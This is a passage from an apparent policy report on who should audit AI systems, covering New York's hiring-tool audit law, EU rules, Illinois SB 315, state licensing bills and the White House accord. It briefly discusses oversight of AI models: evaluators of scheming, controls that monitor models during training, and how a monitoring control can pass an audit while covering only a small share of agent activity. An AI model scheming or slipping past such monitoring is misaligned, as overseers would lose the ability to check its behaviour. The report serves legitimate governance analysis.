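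Public auditing on this scale would also need many people. Stein and colleagues estimate that a regulator for the US AI industry, which they valued at $25 billion in 2024, would need 600 to 900 staff if it had the same ratio of staff to industry size as American aviation, or 100 to 200 if it had the ratio for medical devices. They call these estimates rough, and the industry has grown since. They also compared who does the auditing in each field without measuring how well it works, so their comparison can't prove that public bodies do it better.

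Stein and colleagues would give public bodies the tests that need access to a model's internals or sensitive information. They think private auditors could handle governance, most security work and simple tests of a model's outputs, under public supervision. By one estimate, more than 500 companies in Britain sell AI assurance, a broad term that includes audits, and about 80 of them specialise in it. The estimate is cited in *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research organisation) and CDT.

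### New York's experiment with paid audits

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers must repeat the audit every year, publish the impact ratios for race and gender, and tell applicants about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audit reports and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers.

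The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and 124 of the 391 weren't advertising a job in New York at the time. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two employers buy the same software, the law may require only one of them to get an audit. When Consumer Reports emailed employers to check the results, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

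Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search. Employers probably published good results and withheld bad ones, though *Null Compliance* can't prove it.

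An employer with a bad audit result had a strong incentive to hide it. The law allows employers to keep using a biased tool as long as they publish the audit, but the published figures could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. A lawsuit could cost much more than the maximum fine for one continuing violation, which is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. The city also relied on complaints to enforce the law, and an applicant who can't find an audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

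Even the auditors had trouble getting reliable information. *Auditing Work* draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts. Employers usually rent their hiring software, so auditors needed data from vendors that had no legal duty to provide it. One auditor said it would be easy to select only the rows of data that gave excellent results. A client with no records of applicants' gender assumed that half were men and half were women. Some employers had another department do the audit and called the audit independent.

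The formula misses a lot even when the data are good. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) found that women made up 51.5% of the people registered with Barcelona's public employment agency and 49.8% of those hired, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. But the gender impact ratio for shortlisting was 0.786 for jobs with mid-level salaries and 0.758 for full-time jobs. The study says an audit like New York's would have missed these gaps, which is slightly unfair because New York's rules do count earlier decisions, such as shortlisting, as selections. But they don't require separate figures for full-time or better-paid jobs, so an auditor could follow them exactly and still miss the gaps.

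Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create a strong auditing system that made hiring fairer. She also found that it gave auditors a standard test and led some companies to adopt better practices for their other AI systems.

Much of what we know about the law comes from civil society and academics. The city kept no central register of audits, so researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union's New York branch started a public collection, which preserved the report the employer had taken down. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later analysed the published reports. *Applied and Filtered* cites a 2025 analysis that called 116 such reports "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias".

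Local Law 144 isn't a fair test of commercial auditors in general, because the law itself was probably the main problem. A non-profit hired under it would have had to use the same formula, deal with the same uncooperative vendors and work for a client who could keep its report private. Still, an auditor working for a client found results that the public never saw. A group without a client could have published those results, but it wouldn't have had the data needed to find them.

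### Would licensing help?

One question after New York is whether auditors should need a professional qualification. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people who work in or know AI assurance. The researchers distinguish certification, which recognises an individual's competence, from accreditation, which recognises an organisation's. The interviewees mostly agreed that auditors need technical, legal and risk-management skills, but not on who should certify them, or even on what counts as an audit.

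Groves and colleagues say certification is "not a silver bullet". A certificate can show that someone knows how to do an audit but, as in Gujarat, it doesn't remove the pressure to please the client.

Licensing could exclude small groups, depending on which work needs a licence. Requiring one for every public test of an AI product would be seriously harmful. Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student when she began the work that became Gender Shades, and under such a rule a company could have dismissed her results because she had no licence. Hartmann and colleagues want basic access to AI systems to be open to researchers without formal accreditation. A licence required only for legally mandated audits would not restrict this kind of outside testing.

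Even a limited licence could be hard for a small group to get. The interviewees thought few people would be expert in all three areas and that a team should cover them together. Groves and colleagues note that a firm seeking accreditation might therefore have to show that it employs people with all the skills. A large consultancy could do that easily, but a disability charity with four staff probably couldn't.

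Their proposal for separate certification "tracks" would help, because somebody could qualify in one specialism without becoming an expert in everything. A regulator could also accredit a partnership in which the charity supplied knowledge of disability and an evaluator supplied the statistics. If the large firms wrote the exam, they might fill it with the compliance work they already sell. Groves recommends that policymakers consult civil-society organisations and affected communities closely when setting auditing standards.

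### Which auditor for which job?

A public institute is best placed to test whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, because the work may require secret information and the results could be dangerous to publish. For newer problems such as scheming, specialist evaluators have some of the most relevant experience. The institute could appoint them, so that the AI company couldn't replace them after a bad report.

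Commercial firms are a reasonable choice for checking security controls and records, where established methods exist and there may be thousands of companies to audit. But as New York's experience shows, the client shouldn't decide whether an audit is necessary or whether anyone sees the result.

Public-interest groups are better at finding harms that appear when people use a product, and they should be free to do this without anyone's approval. They are also useful critics of governments' own systems. They would be a poor substitute for a public institute in tests that require access to model weights or military secrets, and it would be unfair to expect them to check every hiring tool on the market.

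Civil-society groups, firms and governments can each do part of an audit. Stein and colleagues divide the work into developing the test, collecting evidence and judging it. For a hiring tool, a civil-rights group could help decide which applicants and stages to compare. A commercial firm with a legal right to the vendor's data could calculate the ratios, and a regulator could then decide whether employers may keep using the tool. Local Law 144 gave nobody the power to make that decision, so an employer could publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

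## What do current laws and agreements require?

Few rules on auditing AI mention civil society. The European Union requires yearly audits of large online platforms and outside checks on some AI products, and it has a voluntary code for the most advanced models. In the United States, Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo a yearly outside audit from 2028, and six companies have signed a promise to the White House. These laws and agreements differ in whom they cover, who may do the audit, what the auditor may see and how early the audit can start.

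### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act sets its strictest rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year. The auditor can enter the company's premises, ask it questions and demand relevant data, including data about algorithms. The auditor then rates the company's compliance as positive, positive with comments or negative. As Hartmann and colleagues explain, a company with a negative rating has a month to act on the auditor's recommendations or justify doing something else.

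Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the platform chooses its own auditor. The auditor must have expertise in risk management and algorithms, can't take a fee that depends on the result, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. In Gujarat, India, environmental auditors filed false reports on industrial plants despite a stricter limit of three years.

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *The DSA's Delegated Acts should strengthen a diverse auditing ecosystem* (2023) points out an imbalance in the draft detailed rules. Platforms would check for themselves that their auditors were independent and competent, while researchers would need a public authority's approval to access platforms' non-public data. The two groups also asked for approved researchers to have access to the unredacted audit reports, which would require very little and would let outsiders check the auditors'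 work.

These audits examine services that people are already using. The Act requires a platform to assess risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them, but the platform does that assessment itself. X's risk reports never mentioned Grok, so an auditor could at best have pointed out the omission after users had begun using Grok to digitally undress strangers.

### Data for researchers

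Article 40 of the same Act is more useful to civil society. It lets researchers, expressly including those at non-profit organisations, ask a platform directly for public data such as posts and view counts. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and use it to study serious risks to people in the EU.

The Commission has enforced this rule at least once. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including failing to give researchers access to public data. Going to court can be too slow. In February 2025 the Berlin non-profit Democracy Reporting International got a court order for X's public data on the coming German election, but X challenged the order and the case was still open when the election ended.

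A group that wants non-public data must apply for vetted researcher status from the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, show that the project needs the data, and publish the results free of charge. Approval covers only that project.

Hartmann and colleagues want the EU to open vetted-researcher access to non-governmental organisations and investigative journalists. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics say a public campaign has already secured this access for civil-society organisations. The difference depends on what counts as a research organisation. The Act's introductory text includes civil-society groups that do scientific research to support a public-interest mission. AlgorithmWatch would probably qualify, but a newsroom, or a charity that occasionally tests a chatbot, probably wouldn't.

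The Commission's delegated act on data access, in force since 29 October 2025, sets out the procedure. It created an online portal for applications and requires platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold. The regulator has up to 80 working days (about 16 weeks) to decide whether to send the platform a formal request. The platform can then ask for changes if the request would expose trade secrets or weaken security. By comparison, AI Forensics published its Grok findings within three days of collecting the images. Vetted access is therefore better suited to a long study of a recommendation system than to an emergency.

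The delegated act lists examples of data that researchers can request, including the results of pre-launch tests of new features. After a release, a vetted researcher might therefore find out what the platform knew beforehand. The Digital Services Act covered Grok's pictures because Grok posted them on X. The Act regulates online services, so a researcher can't use it to examine a model that a developer is still training.

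### Product checks under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, which includes software for hiring, policing and border control. Before selling such a system, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements.

Providers do this assessment themselves for most stand-alone systems, including hiring software. According to Hartmann and colleagues, legislators assumed that providers were best placed to evaluate such complex systems. An outside body checks AI built into products that already need outside approval, such as certain medical devices and machines. Some systems that identify people from their faces or bodies also need an outside check, which a public authority does if the police or immigration services will use them.

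The outside assessor is normally a "notified body", an organisation that a government has approved for the work. The provider must give it full access to the training and test data. If it needs more, it can ask for the trained model, including its parameters, and run its own tests. Specialist evaluators of advanced models have been requesting this kind of legally backed white-box access before a product goes on sale for years. The certificate lasts up to four or five years, depending on the type of system, unless the provider makes a substantial change.

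A civil-rights group can't use this access. A non-profit could in theory apply to become a notified body, but it would have to meet detailed requirements on staff, procedures and quality management, and it would then work for the providers under a duty of confidentiality. It still couldn't check hiring software unless the provider invited it, because the law doesn't require an outside check of that software.

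Civil-society groups have a few smaller roles in the Act. Public bodies and some companies must assess how a high-risk system will affect people's rights before they use it, and the Act's introductory text suggests they could consult civil-society organisations. Anyone can complain to the authority that supervises the market. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request a system's documentation, and can ask for a technical test if the documents are not enough. A women's group could take its suspicions about a hiring tool to an equality body, which could then request this evidence. That may be the group's most practical route, though the equality body would need to be interested and have the staff.

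Hardly any of this has been tested, because the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month.

### Experts appointed by the AI Office

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises their developers. The Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 to check whether the developer has complied with the law, if the developer's documents don't show this, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation by raising an alert.

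The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation on its behalf. It can require access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026.

This is probably the best chance a European civil-society group currently has of examining an advanced model with legal backing. The company couldn't choose the experts or refuse to invite them back. METR and Transluce have already worked for the AI Office, so appointing a non-profit wouldn't be a big change. The experts must be independent of AI providers, which could be a problem for Apollo Research because it charges the companies it evaluates.

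However, the AI Office needs a reason to start an evaluation, so this power doesn't provide for regular audits. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting any version on the market. This would probably have excluded the research prototype that drove most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

### The Code of Practice

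The AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that could pose serious risks across the EU, but it doesn't require them to involve outsiders. The Code of Practice explains how a company can comply with the Act, and its drafters had to decide whether to add this requirement.

In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (March 2025), Soder and Oueslati argued that outside assessment should be the default, with an exemption only for companies that had searched for four weeks and found nobody qualified. They noted that EU law already requires outside checks on syringes and boilers. They also argued that outside assessment would help businesses that depend on AI models. A car manufacturer can insist that its suppliers get certified, but a small European firm building a product on a large American model has to accept the developer's terms. An independent report would give the firm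 information about the model's reliability that it couldn't get itself.

The business case is a good answer to people who think audits only hold companies back. It isn't a reason to prefer civil-society auditors, since a report from a competent commercial firm would help the small company just as much.

The final Code, published in July 2025, came close to what Soder and Oueslati wanted. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model for serious risks before it goes on the EU market, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if it looked early enough and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 working days. It can also do so if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process.

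The exemption for similar models may be the more important one, because the company makes the comparison. It has to consider scores on quick tests and any known changes that might increase the risk, and explain its reasoning to the AI Office. But if a developer releases a slightly better model every two months, each could be similar enough to the last to avoid an outside test, and after a year the sixth model might be very different from the one that outsiders examined.

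Under the Code, evaluators should have the access they need, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. The Code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most risks, which is longer than outside testers have usually had.

To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk, technical skill in testing models and secure ways to handle information. It must also agree to protect the company's secrets. METR would easily meet these conditions, but a disability charity would need a technical partner.

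The Code also says that, after release, companies should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of a model, including a version with few safeguards and the model's written reasoning. Each company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It also promises not to sue them or close their accounts for testing or publishing, as long as they follow certain rules. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for a similar pair of promises in 2024. The company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days. But it still decides who gets access, and the testing has to concern serious risks across the EU. The Code lists four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination isn't one of them, so someone studying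 it would have a harder time arguing for access.

Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these commitments, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the AI Act, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

### What has changed since 2024

Hartmann and colleagues concluded that the AI Act has nothing comparable to Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. This surprised them because the AI Act is meant to help researchers get good data for developing and assessing high-risk AI systems, yet it gives them no right to data from the companies that sell these systems. They proposed amending the Act to allow data access, model access and third-party audits, at least for high-risk systems.

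The Digital Omnibus did not close that gap, though it was an obvious opportunity to do so. Its main changes were the delays and a ban on apps that make fake nude images. The ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, addresses the kind of abuse that AI Forensics documented on X, but it doesn't give AI Forensics any new way to find out what such a product does.

The Code of Practice has improved access for specialist evaluators, but an evaluator that a company turns away can't enforce it. Civil society has gained the most on platforms, where researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since October 2025, and a vetted researcher's application can lead to an order from a regulator. A European research non-profit may therefore be able to get internal data about a chatbot that a company adds to a large social network, but it has no equivalent right if the company sells the same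 chatbot as hiring software.

### The Illinois audit law

In July 2026 Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), the first American law to require outside audits of leading AI developers. The Senate approved it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

Illinois's audit rule applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that develop models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations. Each company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing by the law firm Skadden, that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind.

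California's law for large AI developers has been in force since 1 January 2026, and a similar New York law applies from 1 January 2027. Neither requires an audit. Companies only have to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An earlier version of the California bill would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the conditions an auditor must meet. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result.

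A non-profit could do this work, although the Act doesn't mention civil society. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, Goodfire couldn't audit Anthropic. It's less clear how the rule treats an evaluator that sells software to the developer. Latham & Watkins expects few organisations to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the necessary independence. The reference to contracting suggests a solution in which a large accounting firm signs the report and hires a specialist evaluator for the technical parts. The specialist would depend on the accounting firm for work, and the accounting firm would depend on the developer.

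The auditor has a right to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published. The developer can make the auditor read sensitive material at the developer's offices, stop it from taking copies and restrict its notes.

The audit checks whether the company has complied with the Act, and much of compliance consists of writing a safety framework and following it. If a company commits in its framework to monitoring models under evaluation, for example, an auditor could report a lack of monitoring as a deviation. Without that commitment, the same company might pass. The Act requires frameworks to cover certain subjects, including cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of using models internally, but a company can still set itself easy rules on them.

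The auditor must also assess whether the company has put senior people in charge of its safety rules and given them enough power. This could be the most useful part of the audit. An auditor might learn more by asking who is entitled to stop a worrying evaluation, and how often anyone has done so, than by only checking whether a policy exists.

The audit happens once a year, regardless of what the company is releasing. An auditor could therefore look at how a company handles models that are still in training or internal use, but the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to test a particular model before its launch. Large developers must also give the state a summary, normally every quarter, of their own assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

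Under Illinois law, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and to send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer keeps the unredacted copy. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is stronger on this point because a board committee gets the full report, though that committee belongs to the organisation Transluce is examining. Illinois could improve its law considerably by giving the attorney general the full report in confidence.

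Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so a civil-society group that suspects a sham audit can't sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first penalty would be at most 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a smaller share for a larger company. The EU's maximum penalty for general-purpose models rises with turnover, so for very large companies it doesn't shrink as a share of revenue.

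Illinois's audit requirement is much better than the one in New York City's law on hiring tools. A developer can't privately decide not to publish a bad result, and the report must give the auditor's methods, staff and conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did.

Companies may be able to follow federal rules instead of the Illinois ones. The state agency can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if its standards are substantially equivalent. If the federal government adopted a weaker scheme, it and the companies would probably press Illinois to accept it.

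### Licensed auditors in Virginia and California

*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published on 28 October 2026 by Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI legislation, lists Illinois, Virginia and California. The new measures in Virginia and California concern who would be allowed to audit developers of advanced models, but do not yet require those developers to have an audit.

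Both states are considering independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses or recognises to check AI systems. The government decides what a safe system has to achieve, and the verifiers work out how to test for it. Supporters hope private bodies can hire experts and update their tests faster than a public agency. A 2025 version of the California bill would also have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. That would give companies a strong reason to get certified, but also a reason to choose the least demanding certifier.

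Virginia's HB 797 directed a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. Until they pass one, Virginia has no licensed auditors, no list of companies to audit and no right of access for auditors.

California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for AI verifiers. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit.

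A register would help the public find out who is doing this work. The prohibition could cause problems for public-interest groups, depending on how the state defines an audit. The rule is reasonable if it covers only work done for a client or required by another law. But if it covers any systematic test of an AI product, a non-profit in San Francisco might have to register before counting an image generator's mistakes. Legislators presumably meant to regulate professionals, but a company could use the broader definition to try to silence a critic.

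The California working groups can decide whether verifiers must examine discrimination as well as catastrophic risks, and whether small organisations can afford to qualify. Civil-society groups will need to take part to influence these decisions. Few labour unions took part when New York City consulted on hiring tools.

The Transparency Coalition compares the new auditors to accounting firms and cites Arthur Andersen's collapse as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor. The collapse was a warning to other firms, but it came after Enron's investors had lost their money.

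### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law requiring outside audits of AI models. Several bills would move in that direction, some much further than others.

| Bill | Main idea | Stage at which outsiders would examine a model |
|---|---|---|
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (discussion draft, June 2026) | Rules for advanced AI, with a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers | Depends on the verification rules |
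| Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (2026) | Standards, metrics and evaluation tools | None fixed by its stated purpose |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Compulsory federal testing of the most advanced models | Before release |
| VET AI Act (first introduced in 2024) | Voluntary guidelines for internal and outside assurance | Could apply at any stage |

A draft bill in the US House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, puts independent verification in the same title as the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government. The US Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, is mainly about developing ways to measure AI systems, and better measurements would help every auditor.

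The Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is the strictest proposal. A developer couldn't release a covered model without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and would have to hand over code, training data or weights on request. The bill provides for third-party assessments in the programme, so a specialist evaluator might take part as a government contractor, but a public-interest group probably wouldn't because some of the testing would be classified.

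The VET AI Act, from Senator John Hickenlooper, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators. A court or state legislature could then use them to define a competent audit.

### A review that the public can't read

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review. Before a company releases one of the most advanced models, the federal government can take up to a month to check whether it threatens national security (Newsday, 2026). A month is slightly longer than the 20 working days in the EU's Code.

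Government officials conduct these reviews. A White House official told Semafor that the framework for them was finished by the 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the government called them to a briefing, and that the White House wouldn't comment on whether it would publish those details.

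On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) describes the process as confidential and argues that the government should develop the framework openly. The request is modest because it concerns the rules of the review, such as how long it lasts, what a company has to provide and whether outside experts can take part, and not the test results. There are good reasons to keep secret how well a model can design a weapon, but secrecy about the rules is harder to justify.

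### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose name uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Microsoft did not sign, although its chief executive had joined the calls for embedded evaluators earlier that month.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the four layers of control that the accord asks of companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

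1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

Under the accord quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an outside assessor establishes "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The accord applies earlier in development than most laws, because the controls have to operate during training. An assessor could therefore examine how a company monitors a model that it hasn't finished or never intends to release. OpenAI presented its pilot with four evaluators as a way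 of keeping its promise under the accord.

A control can operate exactly as intended and still be inadequate. If a company intends to review only 1% of its agents' activity and does so perfectly, an assessor who follows the accord's wording would have to report success. Apollo Research's plan for OpenAI is more demanding because it involves checking whether the evidence supports particular claims about how models behave.

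The four layers also give the assessor no stated right of access to documents, staff or models, and they don't require the report to be published. The assessor reports to the board committee, and the accord gives outsiders no way to object if the company wants to keep the findings private.

The accord has no legal force of its own, though it mentions that laws or regulations might follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads the accord as making self-regulation the government's official response to a series of alarming safety failures. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

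A company that advertised its compliance and then skipped the outside assessment might conceivably face a consumer-protection case for misleading its customers. This would enforce the audit only indirectly, and the company could avoid the risk by keeping its public statements vague.

The promise still has some value because six competitors have publicly agreed that internal checks aren't enough, which will make it harder for them to tell a legislature that outside assessment is impossible or too dangerous. Journalists and civil-society groups can also ask each company who its assessor is. A company that has no answer a year later will look bad, but it may face no other consequence.

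### Who counts as an assessor?

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, thinks the accord has a serious gap because it doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and outsiders would have trouble telling which was better.

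One of her examples is a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then assesses them. The Digital Services Act bars an auditor that has sold the platform related services in the previous year. Illinois prohibits a financial interest between auditor and developer, which may or may not cover past consulting work. The accord would allow the firm to do the assessment.

Desai also worries that an evaluator might agree to test a narrow set of controls and write a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, state what they left out and submit their work to independent review.

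Schellman sells accredited assessments of AI, so Desai would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms. Her criticism of the accord is still correct, as its wording shows, but her remedy needs more care. She acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that neither is automatically qualified to assess everything. But if the companies adopted minimum qualifications based mostly on accounting and cybersecurity audits, METR might have to become more like Schellman, and a rights group could not take part.

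Another reason for caution is that reliable tests of AI remain notoriously difficult to build, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). An accredited firm with an unreliable test can produce a professional-looking report that is wrong. For now, requiring every assessor to publish its methods, funding and limits would be more useful, because other people could then judge whether to believe the assessor.

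### Which instruments name civil society, and which reach a model before release?

The table leaves out bills that Congress hasn't passed.

| Instrument | Applies from | Does it name civil society? | Does it reach a model before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 (yearly audits) | In force | No | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 (data for researchers) | In force; procedure for non-public data since 29 October 2025 | Yes, including non-profit researchers | No, though researchers may request the results of earlier tests |
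| AI Act, checks on high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Not as assessors | Yes, but an outsider checks only some products |
| AI Act, experts appointed for the AI Office | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 | No, though a non-profit's experts could qualify | Not if the company uses it only for research or development |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025; voluntary | Not as evaluators | Yes, with exemptions |
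| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | No | Indirectly, through the company's controls and records |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards still to come | Stakeholders can join the working groups | No audit duty yet |
| Virginia HB 797 | Study only; a licensing bill may follow in 2027 | No | No audit duty yet |
| Federal executive order of June 2026 | Framework finished by 1 August 2026; voluntary | Unknown while the framework is secret | Yes, for up to a month, by the government |
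| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | No | Yes, through controls during training |

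## Could a law require civil-society involvement during development?

No law in force in December 2026 makes an AI company involve a civil-society group before it finishes a model. AB 1, a California bill that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December, comes close. According to her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign embedded evaluators to large developers, and developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally. Two campaign groups, Encode AI and Secure AI Project, are co-sponsoring the bill, but the summary lists no duty to consult the people a model might affect.

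### Admit, consult, answer

A law could impose three separate duties. A duty to admit would require a company to let an auditor examine its models or records. A duty to consult would require it to seek the views of affected people, or of groups that speak for them, while its plans can still change. A duty to answer would require it to say what it will do about the findings or advice, and why. A stricter version of this last duty would require the company to act on the findings or advice.

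Suppose a developer plans a voice assistant, and a disability group asks it to collect recordings of people who stammer. If the law requires only consultation, the company can hold the meeting and change nothing. If the law also requires a written answer, the company must state whether it will collect the recordings, and a refusal will look bad later if the assistant can't understand people who stammer. A duty to do what the group asks would give it control over the product, although nobody elected the group and it may be wrong.

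The power to give orders should therefore stay with a public authority. Under AB 1, California's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Specialist evaluators mainly need the company to have a duty to admit them. Rights groups would gain more from the duties to consult and to answer, which are also easier for the company to meet because they don't require giving anyone access to its weights.

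### Six legal tools

| Tool | Whom it binds | What triggers it | How the state enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access right for accredited groups | Developers above a set size | A group's application | An order from the regulator, then fines |
| Auditors appointed by a public body | Developers above a set size | A date or a stage of development | Fines, or an order to stop |
| Audit oversight board | Auditors and developers | Registration, a complaint or an incident | The board strikes off auditors and orders access |
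| Seats on audit teams | Whoever runs a compulsory audit | The start of that audit | The audit doesn't count without the member |
| Purchasing conditions | Companies that sell to the government | A call for bids | The company loses the contract |
| Reduced liability | Only companies that opt in | The company's application | The company loses the protection |

**An access right** would extend the kind of access that vetted researchers already have to large platforms in the EU. A children's charity could ask, for example, whether a planned companion chatbot will discourage users from ending a conversation. But the charity can't ask about a model it has never heard of, so this right needs a public register of planned models. A company could also technically comply without giving useful answers, either by sending thousands of pages or by insisting that its plans are unsettled right up until they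 are final.

Accreditation determines which groups can use the right. Field scans cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found that AI auditing is concentrated in well-resourced places and that groups from the Global South are underrepresented as evaluators. Requiring every accredited group to employ machine-learning engineers would make this worse. A regulator could instead accredit technical evaluators for their skill and public-interest groups for their record of working with affected people. Both should disclose their funding, because otherwise a company could fund a friendly group and help it qualify.

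**Appointing auditors** stops a company from choosing its own examiner, which polluting plants in Gujarat were able to do. The company could still give the auditors access to its offices but make every important decision in meetings they don't attend. A law could prevent some of this by letting the auditor attend the meeting that approves a model for internal use.

A more basic difficulty is finding enough auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill on AI auditing, describes earlier versions of bills on advanced models, health-care AI and companion chatbots that contained audit requirements that never became law. Industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had told legislators that the auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in saying so, but if a state requires more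 audits than the available teams can do well, some of those audits will be very poor.

**An audit oversight board** could help to build that capacity. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues studied audits in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields. Every system they surveyed gave auditors some way to see confidential information, whereas outside auditors of AI struggled to get any. The paper proposed an audit oversight board for AI. The obvious model is the board that Congress created in 2002, after Enron collapsed, to oversee audits of company accounts. It registers accounting firms, inspects samples of their audits and punishes bad work.

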